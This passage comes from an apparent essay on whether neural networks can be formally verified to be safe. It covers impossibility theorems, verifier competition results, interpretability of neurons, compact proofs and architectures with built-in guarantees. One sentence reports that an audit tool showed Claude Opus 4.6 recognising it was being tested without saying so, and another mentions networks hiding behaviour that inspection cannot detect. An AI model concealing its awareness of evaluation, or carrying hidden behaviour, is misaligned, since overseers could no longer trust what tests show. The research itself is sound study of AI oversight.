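*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proposes a bolder idea, a conjecture called the "scaled-down Rice's theorem". It holds that if a fast algorithm can decide a semantic property by reading a circuit, another fast algorithm can decide it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only a limit on the circuit's size. For example, two runs are enough to decide whether a circuit gives the same output for all zeros as for all ones. But deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 by running it can take 2^n runs for n input bits, so if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can decide this by reading the circuit either. The conjecture would therefore imply that P and NP are different.

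Barak and colleagues studied obfuscation, the rewriting of a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. The conjecture would follow if every circuit could be obfuscated, but they proved that some cannot be. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are programs whose original source anyone can recover from any working version of the code, but not just by running it. This also disproved a version of the conjecture in which the algorithm has to work only on a limited collection of circuits, but left the main version open.

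Impagliazzo and colleagues asked what would follow if the main version were false. Suppose that a fast algorithm decides some property F by reading circuits. Suppose also that there is a fairly small circuit S for which changing the output on almost any single input changes whether S has F. Given another circuit C, the algorithm can then help find out whether C ever outputs 1:

1. Use a known randomised method to adjust C so that, if it outputs 1 at all, it probably does so on exactly one input.
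2. Move that input to a random position.
3. Build a new circuit that copies S but flips the answer wherever the adjusted C outputs 1.
4. Run the algorithm for F on both S and the new circuit.

If C never outputs 1, the two circuits compute the same function and the verdicts agree. Otherwise the circuits differ on one random input, and the verdicts probably differ too. So the algorithm for F would help solve the circuit version of the logic puzzle, which is also NP-complete. The published theorem needs S to be sensitive on far fewer inputs than this, and its conclusion is that circuits much smaller than 2^n could solve the puzzle. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the scaled-down theorem is false exactly when the puzzle has a fairly efficient algorithm, but have proved this only for certain types of counterexample.

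This would count against a fast verifier that works on every network, but it matters less to someone who can choose what to build. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that reading a program's structure does help with read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that test each input bit at most once along any path. An algorithm can quickly find out whether such a flowchart can ever output 1 by looking for a path to that output, whereas finding out by running the flowchart can take exponentially many runs.

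### Two impossibility papers from 2026

Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

The first part combines the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues with Rice's theorem for systems that can simulate any Turing machine. It explicitly assumes a class of systems that includes ReLU networks large enough to express any computable function on bounded inputs. The proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so the theorem describes what the class contains, not which of its members training produces.

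The second part is that a tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those while only one of them is aligned. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a stored number θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart.

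A verifier that reads the weights θ can immediately tell the systems in the proof apart. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof lets it use only the system's outputs. The theorem is therefore a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't cover verifiers that read the weights. If P = NP, a verifier could read a ReLU network's weights and check a linear requirement over a bounded range of inputs in polynomial time, so Agarwal's claim that the barrier would survive even if P = NP is false for that problem.

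An experiment in the same paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast but rough method of computing bounds proved this for up to 49% of the region and failed at 64% and above. Agarwal takes this to confirm the theory. But each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A verifier could check every piece in moments and determine whether the network meets the requirement throughout the region. The 49% figure therefore measures how rough the bounding method is, and the network may not meet the requirement everywhere.

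Gumbau Mezquita addresses the finite case with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A single finite system can still be checked, but Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every requirement, whether it holds in all finite systems. The reason is again the halting problem. A requirement can be, in effect, that the system is not a complete record of machine M running until it stops. Some finite system violates this requirement if and only if M stops.

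The theorem is correct, but somebody who deploys one network on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible finite system. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. This result assumes requirements written in a very expressive logic, which a limit on one output doesn't need. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that general alignment requirements do need such a logic, but accepts that not every requirement written in it is hard to check.

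Both papers therefore prove results about very large classes: all sufficiently expressive networks, all Turing machines or all finite systems. Neither proves a theorem about the networks that gradient descent produces.

### What verifiers can settle now

Today's best tools avoid checking most of the 2^n on/off patterns by combining rough bounds with splitting. For example, suppose x − ReLU(2x − 1) must never exceed 0.6 for x between 0 and 1. Over this range, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the whole expression lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation bounds the two terms separately, even though both depend on the same x.

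The verifier then splits the range at x = 0.5. Below that point the unit is off, so the expression is x, which is at most 0.5. Above it the unit is on, and the expression is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. Both halves meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. In a large network, a unit that stays on or stays off for all the inputs being checked needs no split, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

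VNN-COMP, an annual competition, measures how far this gets. Each question consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the requirement or find an input that violates it. According to Kaulen and colleagues, eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. There were 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the main track's 2,699 questions, or 95%. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the questions were about tiny text classifiers with around 4,000 weights each. Results on six of the benchmarks, including some from outside the main track, varied much more:

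| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
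| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu questions show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first attempted them, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty in this table. The largest network, VGG-16, had a perfect score, while the vision transformers, with less than a thousandth as many weights, had the lowest. The choice of questions partly explains this. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary, while the organisers of the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed questions that a basic method could settle.

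The image requirements are also narrow, typically covering small changes to one picture. The controller benchmark requires a property to hold over the system's whole range of states, but its networks have at most six inputs. None of these results comes close to proving that a language model with billions of weights will never reveal a secret.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In one 2025 benchmark of 50 questions, every network violates its requirements, but only on inputs that are hard to find. Two tools nevertheless reported proofs that the requirements held, one for 12 questions and the other for 18. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require tools to output proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

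The competition grew in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams, thirteen tools and 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Building a good verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to. The largest network in the competition was still VGG-16.

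### Hard for which networks?

One of the 2025 benchmarks uses a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with fewer units that stay on or stay off. The rewritten network is harder to verify, so how hard a network is to verify depends on how its weights produce its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. Another benchmark includes networks with the same architecture trained in different ways, some of them intended to make verification easier.

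Like undecidability, NP-completeness is a property of a class of problems, not of a single network, and a smaller class within it can be much easier to solve. For example, two-level lattice networks, which have a restricted design, have their own fast verification algorithms. Five general-purpose tools also settled all 32 questions about the lattice networks in the 2025 competition, some of which had as many as 67 million weights.

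The hardness theorem for the class of all ReLU networks depends on networks whose weights people chose by hand to encode logic puzzles, so that verifying the network is as hard as solving the puzzle. The networks that gradient descent produces from real data are a much smaller class, and the theorem does not establish how hard they are to verify.

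## Are trained networks effectively arbitrary programs?

A class of networks is effectively arbitrary, for a given property, if verifying that property is about as hard for the class as for all networks of that size. The by-construction reply depends on developers being free to choose a program with an easy proof. If training produces an effectively arbitrary class, developers who train a network give up that freedom. If trained networks are more regular, a prover may be able to use the regularity, even though nobody designed it.

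Whether trained networks are effectively arbitrary programs depends on how they are trained. Someone who controls the starting weights, the architecture and the data can make gradient descent produce almost anything. But developers usually start from random weights, use a standard architecture and train on real-world data. The evidence suggests that this gives networks a good deal of structure, but so far people have used that structure to produce short proofs only for very small networks.

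### What gradient descent can produce

The easiest way to get an unverifiable network from gradient descent is to start with one. Suppose somebody sets the weights by hand to encode a logic puzzle, as in the hardness proof for ReLU networks, and then trains the network on examples it already answers perfectly. The error is zero, so the gradient is also zero. Training therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and the network remains as hard to verify as the puzzle is to solve.

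This is a trick, because the person had to know in advance what the network would compute. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a stronger result that doesn't require such knowledge. In their setting, a learner sees random inputs and a hidden function's outputs on them, and must predict the function's output on a new input. They showed that if some polynomial-time algorithm can do this from a polynomial number of examples, a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent can do it almost as accurately. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples, and in this theorem only one.

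In the proof, the network emulates the other algorithm, using some of its weights as that algorithm's memory. Abbe and Sandon choose the wiring and the starting weights so that, when a new example arrives, the gradient update changes those weights in the same way that the algorithm would have changed its memory. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden function. A single starting network can learn every problem that some algorithm can learn within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time. The construction still works with small random errors in every update.

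Parity is an example of what this allows. The input is a list of n bits, and the hidden function reports whether the number of 1s in some secret set of positions is odd. If the secret positions are the first and third, then 101 gives "even" and 110 gives "odd". An algorithm can treat each example as an equation about which positions are in the set, and solve for the set once it has slightly more than n equations. Looking for patterns in the data is useless by comparison, because any two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. Stochastic gradient descent can still learn parity if it starts from Abbe and Sandon's weights.

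The theorem therefore rules out any general proof that gradient descent produces only tame networks. A proof of that claim would have to assume something about the starting weights, the architecture or the data. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

None of this shows that ordinary training behaves this way. Abbe and Sandon's starting weights are elaborately engineered, whereas developers start from random ones. The same paper proves that the result fails when each step averages over a large enough batch of examples and includes a little noise. For parity, the contributions of different examples then almost cancel out. The remaining signal is exponentially small in n, so even a tiny amount of noise hides it. Gradient descent of this kind can learn the parity of k secret positions in polynomial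 time only if k stays fixed as n grows.

The failure extends to random starting weights by symmetry. Random weights are distributed the same way across all positions, so a network that could learn one secret set from a random start could learn any other set of the same size, and Abbe and Sandon had shown that it can't learn a typical one. Ordinary training uses batches and random starting weights, so it is probably closer to this restricted version than to the universal one, though developers' batches are much smaller than the full dataset.

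However, failing to learn parity doesn't make a class of networks easy to verify. The theorems on both sides are about accuracy on typical inputs, while a safety requirement covers all inputs. For example, a network that always outputs 0 almost perfectly matches a function that outputs 1 on only one of 2^n inputs. But if that one input triggers a forbidden command, a verifier has to be able to tell the two apart.

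### A bias towards simple functions

Evidence about ordinary training comes mostly from experiments, many of them on small Boolean functions. Seven input bits allow 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each. Almost all of them are complicated, meaning that no description of the function is much shorter than a list of its 128 answers. There are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so at most one function in 2^28, or about 268 million, has a description that short.

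Networks with random weights are more likely to compute some of these functions than others. Take a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its seven inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 1 in 128 chance that all seven are negative, in which case the unit outputs 0 for every input. If all the functions were equally likely, this one, the simplest, would have only a 1 in 2^128 chance.

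A single unit can compute only a few of the possible functions, but larger networks have a similar bias. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained multi-layer networks random weights and recorded which Boolean functions they computed. Simple functions appeared much more often than complicated ones. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that this is why trained networks predict well on new data, since the patterns in real data also tend to be simple.

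Those networks were untrained, so the argument needs a link to gradient descent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) provides one by comparing how often training produces a particular function with how often random weights that fit the same data produce it. The two frequencies were closely correlated. According to the paper, a preference for simplicity helps only when the data has a simple structure, and it probably makes predictions worse on more random data.

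Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, separated the network's contribution from the data's. They trained networks on Boolean functions of varying complexity and changed the spread of the starting weights, which makes the bias towards simple functions stronger or weaker. They concluded that the ordinary bias is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complicated functions. Networks with a weaker bias made worse predictions when the target function was simple.

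This is good evidence that ordinary training favours a small part of the space of functions. It is less helpful for proving things about a network, because even simple functions can be very hard to prove things about. The Goldbach program is only ten lines long. A version that stops searching at numbers with 100 digits is just as short and always finishes in principle, but nobody could run it to the end, and nobody has proved what it would find.

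A function can also have a dangerous exception and still be simple. In the seven-bit example, naming one input on which the answer should be reversed takes only seven more bits. Even a simple function can be computed by a complicated network, since the ReluSplitter tool makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. A prover works with the weights, so the difficulty of a proof depends on whether the weights compute the function in a simple way.

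### Do networks learn something like a program?

Some researchers believe that training arranges a network's weights into an "effective program" that may be much smaller than the number of weights suggests. They compare the network to a programmable chip, a grid of generic components that an engineer can configure into many circuits. Every configuration takes up the same space, but some circuits are much simpler than others because they leave components unused or repeat the same part. Similarly, some of a network's weights may have no effect, and others may be redundant.

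The hypothesis is more directly relevant to verification than a bias towards simple functions is. A proof about ordinary software follows the program step by step, as the proof of the school addition method did. If a network worked in a few identifiable steps, a prover could follow those steps too.

The best support comes from small networks that researchers have analyzed in detail. Quirke and colleagues found that networks trained to add numbers sort pairs of digits by whether they produce a carry. Michaud and colleagues automatically extracted programs from tiny recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. Nichani and colleagues also proved that, on a simple prediction task, gradient descent on a heavily simplified transformer creates an "induction head", a mechanism that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came after it.

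Defenders also point to functions that ordinary training seems never to find. A network can have weights that compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Defenders expect gradient descent to miss such weights because nothing near them gives a useful slope to follow. Training has a similar problem with parity.

But "effective program" has no generally accepted definition, so the hypothesis is hard to test on a large model. A universal preference for short programs also cannot fully explain how networks learn, because the architecture and the way developers prepare the data both affect the results. Even if training does favor short programs, it could leave a small remainder that belongs to no program. Quirke and colleagues' account of their five-digit network, for example, left out most of its components.

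### Readable neurons in large models

The search for structure in large language models starts with individual units, usually called neurons. For years, most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, thought neurons were a poor place to look. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks save space by storing unrelated concepts in the same neurons. So researchers trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

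In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this had mostly been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these outputs had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

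Much of the mixing that had looked arbitrary came from neurons gradually extending what they detected to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Architecture also affects how easy neurons are to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the overall view a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line between one function and two.

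Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

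So large networks are probably more readable than most researchers thought in 2023. This is evidence against the view that trained networks are randomly structured, but reading a network is much easier than proving something about it. seL4's code was readable too, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years.

The evidence is also about typical text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any one time. In one test, the researchers kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Ignoring the other 3,776 neurons may be reasonable when explaining how the model normally works, but a proof that the model never reveals a secret would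 have to put a limit on what those neurons could do together on the worst possible input.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated a version of this test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% allowance, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many of them. A proof has to deal with the number, so on this measure larger models are getting harder to prove things about even as they become sparser.

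In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings hold for those labs' unpublished architectures, and that people took up interpretability partly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. Labels based on how neurons respond to ordinary text may be least reliable in those situations.

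### Labs step back from complete explanations

Two of the labs that invested most in reverse-engineering networks have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems during 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The long-term aim of Anthropic's team had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey acknowledged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proven difficult, and announced that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

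The amount of work involved helps explain the change. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms that the lab's tools revealed for one prompt of a few dozen words. Even then, the tools captured only part of what the model was doing. AI systems can now do much of this work, and Goodfire already uses them to describe neurons, so human hours are becoming less of an obstacle. It is less clear that more labour would close the gap between the description and the model.

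One of Anthropic's newer methods avoids analysing mechanisms almost entirely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Such a tool can find problems that nobody was looking for, but it can't establish that none remain, as a proof would have to.

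The strong reading of the by-construction reply requires a reason why the system meets its specification, but two of the best-equipped groups in the world have stopped making it their main goal to fully explain why their models behave as they do. None of this shows that complete explanations are impossible, and the labs also had urgent reasons to choose other work, such as recent incidents of misbehaviour by their models.

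### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate that an explanation of how a trained transformer works can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, on the very simple task of outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

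Each network had a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. All 151 turned out to use essentially the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network outputs the number that gets most of the weight. If the numbers are 40, 35, 35 and 35, the 40 gets more than 99% of the weight. If they are 40, 39, 39 and 39, it gets only about 53%, so the network is more likely to make a mistake when the numbers are close.

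There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The networks got 99.92% of them right on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network. It is therefore false that a typical network in the group always outputs the largest number, so Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy instead. They wrote a procedure that computes a number from the weights of any network with this architecture, and proved on paper that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They then ran the procedure on the trained weights. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic in that run.

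They tried 102 such procedures. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Procedure | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some interactions, with a correction | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

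The step from the first row to the second makes the proof about four million times shorter. It works because attention takes an average. Suppose the largest number in the input is 50, the last is 20 and the other two are 10 and 30. A mixture of 10s and 30s cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would on its own. So if the network gives the right answer when the other two numbers are both 10 and when they are both 30, it also gives the right answer for the mixture, and the procedure doesn't have to test the mixture separately.

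The third row goes further by handling parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst about each. This can be much too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes about −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and about −10, proves only that the sum is at least about −10. The correction moves the average of the second part into the first before taking minimums, so the two cancel. The researchers knew where to apply it because they knew which parts of the network varied and which hardly changed.

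Across the procedures, shorter proofs generally went with more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the quantities a proof leaves unexplained. Testing every input explains nothing about the mechanism and leaves about a billion quantities unexplained, roughly one for each possible answer to each possible input. The short proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. Accuracy of understanding mattered too. Among networks given the same kind of short proof, those that followed the simple method more closely tended to get better guarantees, although the relationship was only moderately strong.

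The networks in this experiment were not effectively arbitrary for this property. Training produced the same method from 151 different starting points, and a proof strategy written for one network could be run automatically on all the others. But the guarantees are far too weak for most safety requirements. An average guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and being certain about those requires some other check. The researchers chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could run the network on every case. The transformers also had only one layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

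### Errors with no known structure

Gross and colleagues' explanation captures the main pattern in the weights, but every trained network also contains small deviations from it that look like noise. In the networks they studied, the main pattern in how attention depends on the numbers was about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof still has to allow for the rest, even though an experiment could ignore it. This is the most serious problem they found, and it is likely to get worse in larger networks.

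The difficulty is how the deviations combine. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add a deviation of 0.01, either positive or negative. If the signs are effectively random, the total is typically about 1 in size, but if they all agree, it is 100. A prover who can't rule out the second case must allow for it. In a deep network, each layer also passes its deviations to the next, which may magnify them, so the gap between the typical total and the total the prover must allow for can grow with every layer.

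Gross and colleagues ran into this even with a single layer. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the finished product introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out in full would avoid this, but it takes the extra work that a short proof was supposed to save.

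Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why a network's small errors don't build up. If so, a network could be safe and have a readable main mechanism but no short proof of safety, because its good behaviour also depends on thousands of small deviations not lining up. Under the more hopeful no-coincidence conjecture, sufficiently striking regularities do have an explanation. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would shorten the arguments, but they would no longer be proofs that cover every input.

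### Certifying the stand-in

Researchers have since started to apply formal verification to the interpretability of larger models. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used it to search vision models for circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour) with provable guarantees. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) extended the approach to language models.

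Researchers train additional networks to separate a model's concepts. Each of these networks is a stand-in for part of the model, trained to reproduce that part's output using a small number of active "features", each with a label that people can read. The labels describe the stand-in, so what people learn from them applies to the model only if the two behave alike.

Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the labels are. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about germs, which might lead a safety auditor to block it. After a small change of wording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the same auditor would let it through. They repeated the test on models from five families. For one stand-in for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in the worst layer remained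 after one word was replaced with a synonym. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about two remained. Other stand-ins were more stable, and one kept about 16 after a single synonym replacement.

They then used a verifier to measure the gap between the model and the stand-in. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sentence and collect the internal values that the model produces for versions of it with synonyms.
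2. Enclose those values in a continuous region, which also contains every point in between.
3. Build a network that computes the part of the model and its stand-in side by side and subtracts one from the other.
4. Ask the verifier for the smallest number δ such that it can prove the difference never exceeds δ anywhere in the region.

A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the true gap, so comparing that bound with δ shows how much of δ could be due to the verifier's caution. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. This growth was real, because the search also found larger differences in those layers.

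Ladner and Althoff next retrained a stand-in for the sixth layer of GPT-2, without changing GPT-2 itself. They penalised the stand-in for the size of the difference that the verifier could not rule out, which reduced that difference by about 90%. The retrained stand-in also used fewer features, about 14 at a time on average, which makes it easier to interpret.

Yet they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence that the feature would stay among the strongest after a change of wording. More may stay there in practice, because the verifier gives only a lower limit. But the stand-in was now much closer to the model, so Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability comes mostly from GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts a different next word for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced one word with a synonym. If they are right, the model's features are themselves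 unstable, so a better explanation of the model will not produce a proof that they are stable.

These results also cover one layer at a time. When a verifier pushes a region of possible inputs through the whole model, the region grows at each step until the verifier can conclude almost nothing. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with their matrices. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of layers separately, then checking that every possible output of one block falls within the region verified for the next. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small for this to work.

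One remedy they suggest is retraining the blocks of the language model that cause the trouble, so that their outputs stay within tighter limits. They also recommend designing future language models and stand-ins with verification in mind. A developer who did this would change the network wherever it blocked the proof, as the seL4 team did with their kernel.

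## Can an architecture guarantee a property whatever the weights turn out to be?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights but never its architecture. If a developer chooses an architecture that guarantees some property for every possible setting of the weights, the trained network will have that property regardless of the data or how training went. This is the purest way to build a trained system to be provable, because the proof is about the architecture, which the developer finishes before training begins.

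When an architecture guarantees a property, a person proves once that the property holds for all weights and all inputs. Nobody has to repeat the proof after retraining, whereas a verifier has to start again whenever the weights change.

### A fixed range

The one-weight model from the first section outputs wx, and training on the wrong example pushed it past its limit of 10. One remedy is to pass wx through the sigmoid function,

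σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the model outputs 10 × σ(wx) instead, it stays below 10 for every w and every x. The example that caused the trouble paired the input 2 with the output 8. The new model fits it at w ≈ 0.69 and then outputs about 8.9 for an input of 3, where the old one approached 12.

But the new model can't triple its input, which the old model learned to do from an example pairing the input 2 with the output 6. The new model can fit that example too, but it then outputs about 6.5 instead of 9 for an input of 3. For an input of 0, it outputs 5 instead of 0, whatever w is.

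A simple cap, min(wx, 10), does less damage because it leaves every output up to 10 unchanged, but it can prevent training from correcting an error. If w starts at 6, the capped output for the input 2 is 10, and it stays at 10 when w changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so training doesn't adjust w.

### Monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. A developer might want this from a model that predicts house prices from floor area. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, even if every training example fits the rule.

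A network is always monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation function never decreases, as with ReLU. The constants added to the weighted sums can have either sign. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this layer by layer. Suppose some of a layer's inputs rise and none fall. With no negative weights, none of the weighted sums can fall, and since the activation function never decreases, none of the layer's outputs can fall either. Those outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies there.

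To keep the weights from going negative, the developer can define each one as the square of another number, w = v², and let gradient descent adjust v freely. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this "hard" monotonicity. The "soft" alternative adds a penalty during training whenever the network violates monotonicity on an example. The penalty takes little computation and doesn't restrict what the network can learn, but it guarantees nothing away from the training data.

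Hard monotonicity can cost more than it seems to. With ReLU and no negative weights, a network can compute only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. The square root is monotone but curves the other way. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, point out that such a network cannot approximate √x closely between 0 and 1, however large it is. To see why, suppose its error is never more than e. Its output is then at most e at 0 and at most 1 + e at 1. By convexity, its output at 1/4 is at most

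(3/4) × e + (1/4) × (1 + e) = 1/4 + e.

But √(1/4) is 1/2, so the output there must also be at least 1/2 − e. Both can be true only if e is at least 1/8.

Sartor and colleagues avoid this loss by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. Four layers are then enough to approximate any monotone function, but the network may have to be very large. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that, in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, some monotone functions need exponentially many units if no weight is negative. If negative weights are allowed, polynomially many units are enough to approximate the same functions.

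### Limited sensitivity

An architecture can also help keep very small changes to a picture from changing its label, by limiting how fast the network's outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*LiST* (2026) notes that finding the smallest such constant for a finished network is NP-hard. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit that is easy to find, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

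Designers can avoid this by using layers that preserve distances. A layer with two inputs and two outputs can be a rotation, which preserves distances whatever angle training produces. For larger layers, several formulas turn any table of numbers into weights that preserve distances. Activation functions such as ReLU never increase distances, so a stack of these layers has L = 1 or less, whatever numbers training produces.

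*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this work, compares such formulas with two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards the allowed set, but they may never quite reach it. The other changes gradient descent so that every step stays within the allowed set, which means the guarantee covers only weights produced by this procedure.

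### The certified radius

A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. The gap between the top two scores is the margin, M. Suppose that somebody changes the input by a distance r, which changes the winner's score by a and a rival's score by b. The Lipschitz constant limits the change in the scores taken together, so

a² + b² ≤ (L × r)².

The rival catches up only if b − a is at least M. For a given value of a² + b², the difference b − a is largest when the winner falls by exactly as much as the rival rises, and it then equals √2 × √(a² + b²). So b − a can never exceed √2 × L × r, and the label cannot change as long as

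r < M / (√2 × L).

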